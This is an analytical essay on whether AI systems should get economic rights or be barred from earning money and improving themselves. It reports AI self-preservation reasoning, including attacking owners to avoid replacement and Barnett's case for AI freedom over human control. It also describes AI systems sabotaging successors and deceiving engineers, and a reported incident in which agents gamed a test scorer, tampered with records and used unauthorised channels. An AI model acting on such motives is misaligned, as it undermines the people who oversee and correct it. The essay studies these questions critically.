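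The human motive for attacking an AI model is commercial. If a model's goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent, the owner has a reason to replace it. If the old model resisted, the police and the courts would side with the owner. A model that predicted this would have a reason to act first, and against everyone who might help the owner. The owner would benefit from the replacement, while the rest of the world would share the risk.

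### Why a promise of peace isn't enough

Humans and the AI can't rely on a contract not to attack each other, because if the AI broke it and won, there would be no court left to enforce it and perhaps no one left to bring a lawsuit. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help either, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

A law against deleting AI systems looks more promising. If it led people to be less harsh toward an AI that didn't attack them, 1,500 would shift from humans to the AI in the bottom-left cell. The AI would then prefer obeying (1,500) to fighting (1,000), and humans would still prefer exploiting it (3,500) to leaving it alone (3,000). The result would be a kind of peace, though an unpleasant one for the AI.

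But this works only because there is 5,000 to divide, which is enough to give the AI the more than 1,000 it needs and humans the more than 3,000 they need. If a one-sided victory were worth 3,999 instead, no division could satisfy both. Salib and Goldstein add that the AI would doubt the law would last, since people would lose money by honouring it. People might also decide to attack while the AI was still weaker.

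### How trade could change the game

Contracts for ordinary goods and services avoid some of these problems because both sides gain from them. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing power. Without an enforceable contract, which lets a cheated side sue, each side would be tempted to take what it was promised and give nothing back. In the model, each side's payoff is 3 if both keep the deal, 2 if one breaks it and 1 if both do.

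Each exchange earns a side only 3, compared with 5,000 for a successful attack, but an attack can succeed only once, whereas trade can go on indefinitely. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking, so both have a reason to keep the peace even though neither has promised to.

The other two rights make the contracts worth having. If AI systems couldn't own property, an owner could confiscate whatever they were paid. If they couldn't sue over damage, people could force a system into an agreement by threatening to destroy it. With all three rights, the shop agent could keep its profit, sue a supplier that failed to deliver, and claim compensation from a competitor that wrecked its server.

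The figure of 1,667 exchanges makes peace look easier to sustain than it is. In the model, a player that attacks ends up with 5,000 in total, as if it had to hand back its earlier earnings. A real player would keep those earnings and compare the 5,000 only with the trade still to come, so it would stay peaceful only if it expected at least 1,667 more exchanges, no matter how many it had already made.

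The model also gives an exchange ten years from now the same value as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean more exchanges were needed, but this is true only if the discount is very small. If each exchange counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. An AI that expected to trade thousands of times a day for decades might still prefer to trade, but one that expected people to replace it next year might well prefer to attack.

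Trust is also a problem because, even with contracts, a player that expects an attack does better by attacking too. If peaceful trade is worth 10,000 to the AI, it should keep the peace as long as it thinks the chance that humans will do the same is more than one in six. If trade is worth 5,001, it has to be 99.9 per cent sure that they will.

Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while AI systems are still too weak to threaten anyone. People would show that they meant to cooperate by giving up profit they could simply take. Such rights might be hard to withdraw later, but Salib and Goldstein expect people to unite against AI rights if an AI system did something frightening. That is reassuring for people, but a well-behaved AI system could lose its property because of what another system did, so making the rights easier to revoke also gives everyone less reason to keep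 the peace.

There is some evidence that trade has this effect on humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Most studies of war also find that countries fight less when they depend on each other economically. But the article's own examples of preventive wars include the First World War, which broke out between countries that traded heavily with each other. People who trade also have much in common that they might not share with an AI system.

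### Lasting goals and comparable power

The argument requires AI systems with lasting goals, because a system has to care about the 1,667th exchange while it is making the first. It isn't obvious what would have those goals, since, as Pearson notes, the same agent software can call more than one language model. If the shop's owner switches models on Tuesday, it is unclear whether Wednesday's agent should be liable for what Monday's agent did.

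Yonathan Arbel, working with Salib and Goldstein, has proposed an answer called the algorithmic corporation. An authority would issue a digital certificate, and whichever system held the matching secret key could act for the corporation and use its assets. This would give a court something to fine. But Pearson points out that the entity that loses the money may not be the one that made the decision. The proposal also requires a human owner on record, so it wouldn't cover an agent that nobody owns.

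Comparable power between humans and AI systems matters because economic rights would change little if either side were much stronger. People can switch off a weak system, so it poses little danger with or without rights. Salib and Goldstein write "We are dead either way" about a system strong enough to defeat humans with almost no losses, since it would have no need to trade.

In between, they think the losses from war would keep both sides negotiating even as AI systems grew stronger. In their example, war destroys 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each expects 40 per cent from fighting, so each would accept any deal that gave it more. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 90 per cent, it expects 72 per cent from fighting and humans expect 8. The two can still make a deal that avoids war, but humans can't hope to keep more than 28 per cent,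 so they may no longer be in charge.

### Whether people would have anything to sell

Salib and Goldstein accept that the argument fails if AI systems no longer have a reason to trade with people. People could sell land and other resources, but only once. After that, they would have to sell their labor.

People could still sell their labor even if AI systems were better at every job. Suppose Alice, a lawyer, earns $1,000 an hour and could do her tax return in half an hour, while Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice should hire Betty, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Economists say that Betty has a comparative advantage at tax returns. In the same way, an AI system that was superb at mathematics might pay people to look after its servers.

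Alice's time is limited, but an AI system can run another copy of itself. Salib and Goldstein reply that a copy still needs chips and electricity. If chips are scarce, the AI gains by hiring people, who don't need chips to work. If electricity is scarce, people are using power that the AI could use, and it might do better to seize the supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They suggest that a very capable system might solve its energy shortage by inventing fusion reactors, which would leave chips as the scarce resource, but this is only a hope.

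Even if chips are scarce, comparative advantage guarantees only that people will have work, not that it will pay enough to live on. If repairing a server takes a robot three chip-hours and a chip rents for $2 an hour, no AI system will pay a person more than $6 for the repair. If the rent falls to 20 cents an hour, the limit falls to 60 cents. If AI systems find uses for chips that make an hour worth $200, the limit rises to $600. Salib and Goldstein describe a future like the $600 case, in which people become very wealthy, but admit that nothing guarantees it.

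If anyone can easily copy a shop agent whenever the business looks profitable, competition will push an agent's income down towards its running costs. Fines would then deter the agent little more than they deter one whose shop is failing. Copies that share a goal could also act together and soon outnumber people. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AI systems any right to reproduce.

### Whether wealth would pay for a later attack

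People who want to bar AI systems from earning money fear that it would give the systems leverage. An AI could trade peacefully for ten years, spend its profits on computing power and weapons, and attack once it was sure to win. Salib and Goldstein think this could happen if a moderately powerful system used its rights to become so strong that it no longer feared a war or needed to trade.

Their main answer is that, without rights, a moderately powerful system would attack anyway, so at worst the rights postpone the conflict. This depends on the claim that war is otherwise nearly certain. If engineers could keep such systems under control for another ten years without granting them anything, rights might make a manageable danger unmanageable. Even if war were certain, people might prefer to fight it early, when they had some chance of winning.

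Their other answer is to attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems to buy weapons or political influence and require them to keep records of how they used computing power. Courts would set penalties according to how much a violation helped the AI become uncontrollable, since the violation might not have harmed anyone yet. An AI system with property has something to lose, so a fine could deter it. Fines would work for small violations but wouldn't deter an AI that was about to win a war, so the authorities would have to catch it long before then.

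People could also make victory over humans less valuable to AI systems. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI attacked. People could live without those chips more easily than AI systems could. Even an off switch that worked only some of the time would make an attack riskier.

### Freedom as a reason not to escape

Salib and Goldstein want to prevent a war, but an AI system could also cause trouble by lying to its developers or copying itself onto other computers. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that legal freedom would remove much of the motive for both. If developers delete any model that reveals unusual goals, a model with such goals has a strong reason to hide them. If it could pursue those goals lawfully, it could be open about them and bargain for what it wanted.

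Barnett thinks the policy would have little downside if engineers turned out to be good at giving AI systems the goals people want. A well-designed system could donate its earnings to the people it was meant to serve. He would combine legal freedom with some controls, and wouldn't give AI systems every right they asked for.

A commenter on the essay objects that any legal limit gives an AI system a reason to look for ways around it. If AI systems can't own property, some will try to own it secretly. If they can own property but can't release a dangerous virus, some may look for a way to profit from secretly releasing one.

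Barnett answers with the example of an AI system that only wants to make paperclips and is about as capable as a human. Stealing wire would risk imprisonment or deactivation, either of which would end its paperclip production, so it does better to buy the wire. But the same reasoning can favour a crime that pays well enough. If releasing the virus would double the AI's wealth and getting caught would leave it with nothing, it should go ahead whenever its chance of getting caught is below 50 per cent. The commenter adds that most people never seriously consider such plans because they badly want to fit in, and doubts that powerful AI systems would share this desire.

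Barnett's argument is strongest when an AI system wants something harmless that the law currently denies it. Letting a system buy paperclips, for example, removes its reason to steal them. But money would also help a system that wanted something the law could never allow, and developers might not know which kind of system they had.

### Peaceful and violent loss of control

Barnett also questions whether people should always try to stay in charge. He distinguishes two ways they might lose control. In violent disempowerment, AI systems kill people, rob them or take away their rights. In peaceful disempowerment, people's share of wealth and influence shrinks, perhaps to very little, but they keep their property and legal protections and may live better than before. He compares this to the Industrial Revolution, when the landowning aristocracy lost its dominance but many of its members remained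 rich.

Barnett sees a large moral difference between raising children and the usual approach to controlling AI. Parents accept that their children will grow up, make their own choices and perhaps become powerful. If an AI system had a mind as sophisticated as an adult's, Barnett thinks it would be wrong to deny it the same freedom just because it wasn't biological. He imagines parents who genetically engineered a child to serve them and rewrote its preferences whenever it wanted anything else. Most people would find that horrifying, and he thinks the usual approach to controlling AI is uncomfortably similar.

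The moral argument depends on AI systems having preferences that matter, and nobody knows whether they do or will. Barnett leans towards judging a being's moral worth by its capacity for meaningful preferences. Someone who thinks moral worth also requires the ability to feel pleasure or pain might accept his comparison with children but deny that it applies to AI. Barnett accepts that people know far more about how children turn out than about how AI systems will, and he favours giving AI systems freedom gradually.

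The comparison with aristocrats is less comforting than it looks, because aristocrats owned land that the new industries needed and could invest in those industries or work in them. People who had nothing left to sell would have to rely on AI systems choosing to respect their property. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns against almost the same future that Barnett is willing to accept, and argues that institutions probably would not keep looking after people they no longer needed. If this is right, disempowerment might begin peacefully but not stay that way. That risk matters more to the case for a ban than whether human control is valuable in itself.

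### What Argentina proposed

President Milei's plan for AI-run companies is the closest any government has come to these ideas, though his description made it sound closer than it is. He sent the draft law to the Argentine Senate in May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). In June he wrote in the Financial Times of "non-human corporations" in which AI agents or robots would exercise independent judgment. He argued that legal personhood would let the state tax, supervise, punish and even close these companies, according to tportal's *Tvrtke bez direktora, zaposlenika i vlasnika?*. His argument resembles Salib and Goldstein's view that an AI system needs rights before legal penalties can deter it.

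The bill itself is more cautious. CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* reports that an "automated company" would need a human administrator, who could let AI make decisions but would have to supervise the results. The company would be liable for any damage its AI caused. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, adds that the bill requires a human promoter with unlimited liability, who would have to pay the company's debts out of her own pocket. This partly answers Harari's objection that nobody would have anything personal to lose.

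If the owner of the online shop turned it into an automated company, the agent could run it without any employees. But the money would belong to the company, and a human administrator would have to monitor how the agent spent it. Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped write the bill, told reporters that automated companies already existed in some forms, such as supermarkets without cashiers.

In July, a government representative said that no companies or investments were yet tied to the bill. It was still only a proposal on 2 October, when Abel (2026) wrote in *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA, sin supervisión* that it showed some leaders' fascination with technology more than a real business opportunity. Argentina's Congress does not appear to have passed it since.

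### Property without self-improvement

Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems own property, but they oppose giving them a right to improve themselves. They think such a right would make people less safe, because an AI system that could quickly become much stronger would upset the balance that makes peace worthwhile. People who expected this would have a reason to attack or to take back the AI's other rights, and the AI would know it. The duties they suggest for AI systems include a ban on improving their own capabilities without human oversight. Salib has argued separately that AI systems might not want to improve themselves, but his article with Goldstein doesn't rely on this.

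A legislature could therefore let the shop agent keep its profit and rent computers to run on, but forbid it from training a better model on them without human oversight. Someone who accepted Salib and Goldstein's argument could support Representative Khanna's ban on self-improvement and oppose Ohio's ban on ownership.

Barnett's moral argument is harder to limit to property. Adults are free to educate themselves, so if a sophisticated AI system deserves an adult's freedoms, it would seem to deserve some freedom to improve itself. He allows for restrictions that protect others, and a ban on unsupervised self-improvement could be one of them. But on his view, the danger would have to justify the ban, and lawmakers would have to weigh the AI's interests as well as people's.

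## Would AI systems seek capability and money for themselves?

Barnett's comparison with children, Salib and Goldstein's fear of a war, and much of the case for each ban all assume that AI systems will want things. A shop agent with its own bank balance is more worrying if it would look for money without anyone telling it to. Whether or not it has feelings, an AI system wants money in the relevant sense if it reliably acts to get it across many situations, including ones where nobody has asked it to.

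### Why different goals might call for the same things

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that capable agents with almost any goal would have reason to survive, keep their goals, improve themselves and gather resources. For example, a machine that calculates digits of pi and a machine that makes paperclips could both do more with extra computers, and both would fail if somebody switched them off. Bostrom calls this pattern instrumental convergence, because agents with very different goals converge on the same means.

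Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that the thesis combines two claims, that money and capability would be useful to an AI system and that the system would probably pursue them. The first claim is weak support for the second, because something useful may not be worth pursuing. Gallow could do a lot with a billion dollars, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, since the attempt would take too much of his time and might fail. Similarly, an agent whose only goal was to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the milk if it stopped to make itself smarter.

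### What the mathematics proves

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to replace such examples with a proof. They studied agents that move between a finite number of states, collect a reward in each, and always follow the best possible plan.

Suppose the shop agent can let its owner switch it off for good, or it can stay on and then settle permanently into selling either shoes or books. It cares only about where it ends up. If the three endings are worth 5, 3 and 1 to it, in some order, there are six possibilities:

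| Switched off | Sells shoes | Sells books | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | Accept shutdown |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | Accept shutdown |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | Stay on |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four cases out of six. If the agent could choose among nine lines of business, staying on would be best in nine-tenths of the possible orderings. The agent avoids shutdown because staying on can lead to several outcomes and shutdown to only one, even though nothing in the table gives it a survival instinct.

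The general proof works by swapping rewards. If a set of rewards makes shutdown best, exchanging the reward for shutdown with the reward for selling shoes makes staying on best. Every set of rewards that favours shutdown is therefore matched by one that favours staying on, and the extra endings available by staying on add more sets of the second kind. Turner and colleagues prove that this works whenever one choice leads to a set of lasting outcomes that contains a copy of the set the other leads to. They apply the result to Pac-Man, where most ways of assigning rewards make it best to avoid being eaten, even if they are nothing like the game's real scoring.

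They define power as how well an agent could do on average across many possible goals. If each ending is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, an agent that has been switched off can expect 1/2. An agent that can still choose between shoes and books can expect 2/3, the average value of the better of two random draws. By this definition, an agent has more power if it stays on.

The theorem assumes an agent that finds the best plan and sees all of its surroundings, which real AI systems rarely do. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future, so an agent that favors near-term reward might behave differently. The count gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, although developers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits but expect their main conclusions to hold more widely.

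Their proofs also concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. They only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Even power as they define it isn't always worth seeking. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner gives an example in which one move leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3, but the move to less power is best for two-thirds of randomly chosen goals.

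### Would an agent with random goals want money?

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires come at random from all possible desires. If she faces a single choice between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is buying a larger computer. This is because Gallow draws her desires so that for every set that favours buying the computer, an equally likely set favours the other action. For example, Sia might want to know more digits of pi but not want to stop calculating to collect hardware.

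When Sia has more options, or a series of choices to make, Gallow does find that she tends to choose actions with predictable results and actions that leave her more choices later. In many decisions, she also tends to keep her present desires. These tendencies can be slight, as in one of his three-option examples, where she picks the options with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

He finds no general tendency to seek money or self-improvement. Self-improvement may even be less likely than the alternatives, because Sia can't easily predict what she would do once she was smarter. A preference for having choices later doesn't guarantee caution either. If Sia could either stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and faced the same choice again each time she survived, most of her possible plans would involve playing at least once.

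Gallow therefore denies that random goals would favour most of the means on Bostrom's list. His result is a good answer to the claim that nearly every possible mind would hoard resources, but a weaker one to worries about real products, because companies don't give their agents random goals. If an owner tells an agent that runs a shop to maximise profit, the agent seeks money because that is its goal, and a theorem about random desires doesn't make this less likely.

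### How much power would it want?

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that an agent can want power without wanting a catastrophic amount of it. He would find money useful, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To show that AI systems would disempower humanity to gain power, one would have to show that they cared too little about anything else to hold back. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without trying to wipe out every competitor.

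Thorstad also discusses a theorem that does deal with resources. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modelled a universe made up of regions, with an agent that moves resources to wherever they best serve its goals. If those goals don't depend on what happens in the region where people live, the agent strips that region of resources whenever doing so furthers them. Thorstad replies that this is true but unsurprising, since he likewise uses coffee beans for his own ends without caring what happens to them. The model's designer decides how much weight the agent gives the human region, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't show that real designers would make that weight small.

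He thinks the theorems generally assume an agent clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand or care why it shouldn't. His objection is strongest against predictions of extinction. The case for barring AI systems from earning money can rest on a much milder prediction. A shop agent that wanted money just enough to hide some from its owner could keep paying its own bills, even if it had no interest in power over people. A ban on self-improvement depends more on the catastrophic predictions, at least when its supporters argue that AI systems might fight to stay in control.

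### Whether an AI would fear its successor

Peter Salib, co-author of the case for economic rights, accepts instrumental convergence but draws a surprising conclusion from it. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, makes three claims:

1. An AI system with its own goals has reason to fear a more capable system, even one it builds itself.
2. A system that can improve itself will probably see this danger before it knows how to avoid it.
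3. Systems that don't want to improve themselves could cooperate to prevent it.

An AI would have the same reason as people to fear building a more capable AI, because it can't be sure what goal the new system will have. If a paperclip-making AI rewards its successor for each paperclip the successor makes, the two will compete for steel. Sharing a single reward between them doesn't solve the problem, because a system may learn a different goal from the one its reward measures. Researchers trained one AI to open chests with keys in settings where chests always outnumbered keys. When they then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key, though half of them were useless. In the same way, the original AI might have learned to pursue bending metal, and its successor might learn to pursue casting it. To pass on its real goal, the original would have to find that goal among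 billions of weights, which human engineers can't yet do either.

This argument assumes that an agent wants to protect its present goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a philosophy paper, denies that rationality requires this. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. This objection weakens Salib's argument less when an AI builds a separate successor, because the original still exists and has the same goals. A rival that takes its steel is therefore still bad by the original's standards.

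Salib's second claim depends on the order in which AI systems gain three abilities: seeing the danger, improving AI, and aligning a more capable system with their own goals.

| Order of appearance | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| See danger, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor |
| See danger, align, improve | Waits until it has learned to do both |
| Improve, see danger, align | Improves for a while, then waits |
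| Improve, align, see danger | Improves without stopping |
| Align, see danger, improve | Improves as soon as it can |
| Align, improve, see danger | Improves as soon as it can |

He thinks the order in the top row is by far the most likely. Most people can understand why a smarter machine might be dangerous, only a few can build a better one, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicted that progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the decision were up to AI systems.

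But an AI that sees a danger may still decide to take the risk. Suppose a model that only wants as many paperclips as possible could make a million by staying as it is. A successor would make ten million if it shared the model's goal and none if it didn't. The model should build the successor if it thinks the chance of a shared goal is better than one in ten. If it expected its developer to delete it next week, a much smaller chance would be enough, because it would have little to lose. Salib himself expects people to stop running old models once they have better ones.

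The model also loses its reason for restraint if it can check its successor's goals. Salib answers that if checking is easy, people will probably learn to do it too, which would be excellent news. The dangerous case is a model that can check when its engineers can't, because its earlier caution would then have only delayed the problem.

The argument also doesn't cover a model that improves AI because somebody tells it to. Salib warns that people could lose the benefit of AI's caution by raising its capability themselves, and that simple tools with no sense of their own goals could help them. Something like this already happens. In research by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 made training data for a more capable model. Fear of a successor didn't stop it, perhaps because it had no lasting goals to protect or didn't regard the other model as a threat.

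Salib's claim that AI systems could cooperate may be the least reassuring. He suggests they could show each other their code, which would make their promises easier to trust than promises between countries. They might then stop people from building better models by putting bugs in the code or corrupting the data. He thinks this could protect people from harm they would otherwise bring on themselves. But engineers who let a frontier model write its successor's training code would have to worry that the model had a motive to sabotage it, and a model willing to deceive them for that reason might deceive them for others.

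If Salib is right that fear of a successor would deter AI systems from improving themselves, that weakens one argument for banning self-improvement. It doesn't weaken the argument for banning earning, because a model that expected its developer to replace it would have more reason to want savings.

### What models say they prefer

Researchers can also ask models about their preferences. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had 23 language models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes and concluded that the models had coherent values. Some choices suggested that a model valued its own well-being above people's. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether such preferences hold when the task changes.

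They asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 50. The list included saving a life in one of seven world regions, receiving $1 million, an AI gaining 100,000 high-end chips, stopping a shutdown, and stopping an edit to the model's values. Each model faced the same choices with no stated task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. It could reason briefly before choosing. Every pair appeared 20 times in each setting, with the options reversed half the time, so each model made 122,500 choices.

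The broad order of preferences hardly changed between settings. The rankings from any two settings had an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But about 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate at which a model would trade one for the other was about 2.5 times the lowest.

When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in six of the seven regions. It did so in two regions when writing a video script and in none in the other three settings.

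The essay result gives Salib only weak support. The model seems to want less self-modification in its essays, but that preference vanishes when it writes a news article, so it is poor evidence of a settled desire. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the model's preferences really change or whether it is guessing what its user expects. The model also gave up nothing by choosing as it did. A better test would be to give a shop agent a real chance to keep some of the profit, without suggesting that it should, and see what it does in many different shops.

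### What the agents wanted in July

Behaviour is better evidence, though researchers can only infer motives from it. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

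OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the following month. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents were taking a test called ExploitGym in separate environments but communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with the records. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that the agents' main aim was to understand how the scorer worked.

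This looks more like cheating on an exam than trying to become independent. The investigators' summary doesn't describe the agents as trying to build successors or save money for later. Even so, the incident supports part of the argument for instrumental convergence. The narrow goal of passing a test led the agents to seek information and access that nobody had given them, and to work together to get it. An agent trying just as hard to increase a bank balance might look for money in places its owner never intended.

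It also complicates Thorstad's hope that more capable agents would understand why some actions are wrong. At least one agent worked out that another was probably attacking Hugging Face, called this malicious and refused to take part, according to an excerpt in LessWrong's posting of the *Brief independent investigation*. This shows that an agent in that test could recognise a wrong and act on that judgement, but there were many agents, and one refusing did not stop the attack.

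The evidence about motives has limits. Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days, according to beSpacific's repost of the report (2026), and concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July. Noze adds that 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined were fake, so an agent's recorded reasoning may not show what it was doing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for fuller investigations into whether particular training runs rewarded such behaviour. Developers might be able to train the behaviour away if training rewarded it, but if it came from a general pressure to finish hard tasks, it could return wherever an agent had a difficult target, including a sales target.

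### If AI systems want nothing

Even if AI systems only ever sought money or capability as part of a job somebody had given them, a company could still tell its frontier model to build the best successor it can, then stop reading the code because a rival is catching up. This danger comes from the company's haste and doesn't require the model to seek anything for itself, so most of the reasons for banning unsupervised self-improvement would remain. The reasons for the proposed ban on long-term planning agents would also remain if people gave such agents distant goals that were easier to reach without interference.

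If AI systems wanted nothing for themselves, the case for barring them from earning money would change more than the case for barring self-improvement. Such an agent wouldn't hide its savings or hire a lawyer to save itself. But if its owner told it to reinvest every dollar and then forgot about it, it could keep trading for as long as it could pay for its computers. A rule against AI systems owning property would do little about this, because the money would legally belong to the owner. Requiring the owner to supervise the agent and pay for the harm it does would address the problem more directly.

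If AI systems had no lasting goals, economic rights would lose most of their value as a safety measure, because the systems would have no reason to fear a fine or start a war.

Legislators can regulate what AI systems do without first settling what the systems want. If a law banned only earning or self-improvement that an AI had chosen for itself, a company could escape the ban by showing that it had given the order. Legislators could prevent this by banning any step toward earning or self-improvement that no person had reviewed, regardless of who wanted it.

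## How far AI systems already improve themselves and earn money

How urgently a law against unreviewed self-improvement or earning is needed depends on how close AI systems are to doing either on a large scale. For self-improvement, whether each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner matters more than the share of research that AI does. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades without causing runaway improvement.

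### When each improvement speeds up the next

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard economic model of research. Let *A* stand for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when engineers find a way to train an equally capable model with half the computing power. If *L* is the amount of research effort, efficiency improves at the rate

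d*A*/d*t* = *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here λ is the return to research effort. When λ equals 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and λ is lower if researchers get in each other's way. The other exponent, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers produces slower percentage growth as *A* rises. Industries from farming to semiconductors have followed this pattern and needed more and more researchers to keep growing at a steady rate.

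Now suppose AI systems do all the research, and research effort rises in proportion to *A*. Replacing *L* with *A* makes the growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ−β), so progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is 1, that is about 81 per cent as long when β is 0.7 and about 123 per cent as long when β is 1.3.

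The table assumes that λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| | β = 0.7 | β = 1 | β = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 9.7 months | 12 months | 14.8 months |
| Fifth doubling | 5.2 months | 12 months | 27.6 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.8 months | 12 months | 78 months |
| All ten doublings | 4.7 years | 10 years | 30 years |

Ten doublings make training about a thousand times more efficient. Here, β determines whether that takes five years or thirty, and nobody has measured β well for AI.

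In the left-hand column, the doubling times become so short that efficiency would be infinite after 64 months. This is impossible, so the equation must stop being true before then. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, prove a general version of this result: growth can become infinite in a finite time if, and only if, improvement rises more than proportionally with capability. They add that a data centre's power supply and the speed at which it moves data limit improvement, however capable the software is.

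The right-hand column is a problem for Good's prediction of an intelligence explosion, because here AI does all the research and progress still slows down. Progress could also speed up a great deal while people still do some of the work, so the danger doesn't necessarily begin when the last human leaves the process.

### Limits from computing power and experiments

Research effort probably rises more slowly than *A*, because researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for the final training of models. An AI system that has ten times as many ideas can't test ten times as many on the same hardware, though it might choose more informative experiments.

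AI may also be good at improving only part of the process. Suppose a training run costs $100 million, half for work that AI can make cheaper and half for work that it can't. If AI makes its half ten times cheaper, the run costs $55 million. If it makes that half a hundred times cheaper, the run still costs $50.5 million. Progress speeds up and then stalls until AI learns to improve the other half, a pattern that Cunningham and his co-authors call a growth spurt.

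Some better algorithms help only in bigger training runs. In an extreme case the economists describe, capability equals the computing power used in training multiplied by either that computing power or the quality of the algorithms, *A*, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of computing power, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing, so a company could keep improving its algorithms without getting a better model until it had more chips.

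Money can remove some of these limits, since better models bring in revenue that pays for more hardware. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* notes that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. But this loop can run only as fast as developers build data centres, and local opposition led them to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

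### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues test whether the loop is already strong enough to speed up by itself, with no extra staff or hardware. They multiply three quantities:

1. how much efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort
2. how much research effort grows when models become more capable
3. how much more capable models become when efficiency grows

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into one score, is the measure of capability. Efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year, so the first quantity is taken to be 1. Past models suggest about 6.5 for the third. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra ECI point adds at least 15 per cent to research effort.

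The evidence suggests a figure of about 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later estimated that another of its models, Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain, and the economists think even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

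This is the best estimate available, but it could easily be reversed. In another study the economists list, efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and their other numbers unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and the loop is already sustaining itself. But if AI only doubled the staff's productivity, each point added about 4 per cent, which is too little on either estimate. Research effort may also have grown faster lately than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

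An average over 16 points could also hide a recent increase, since the latest points may be worth much more than the early ones. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

### How much of the research AI does

The fourfold figure came from asking people how much AI helped them, which they are bad at judging. In a 2025 trial by Joel Becker and colleagues, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. The reviewers thought Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample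 and the framing of its questions. They also objected that the argument overlooked that research could speed up substantially before AI did all of it.

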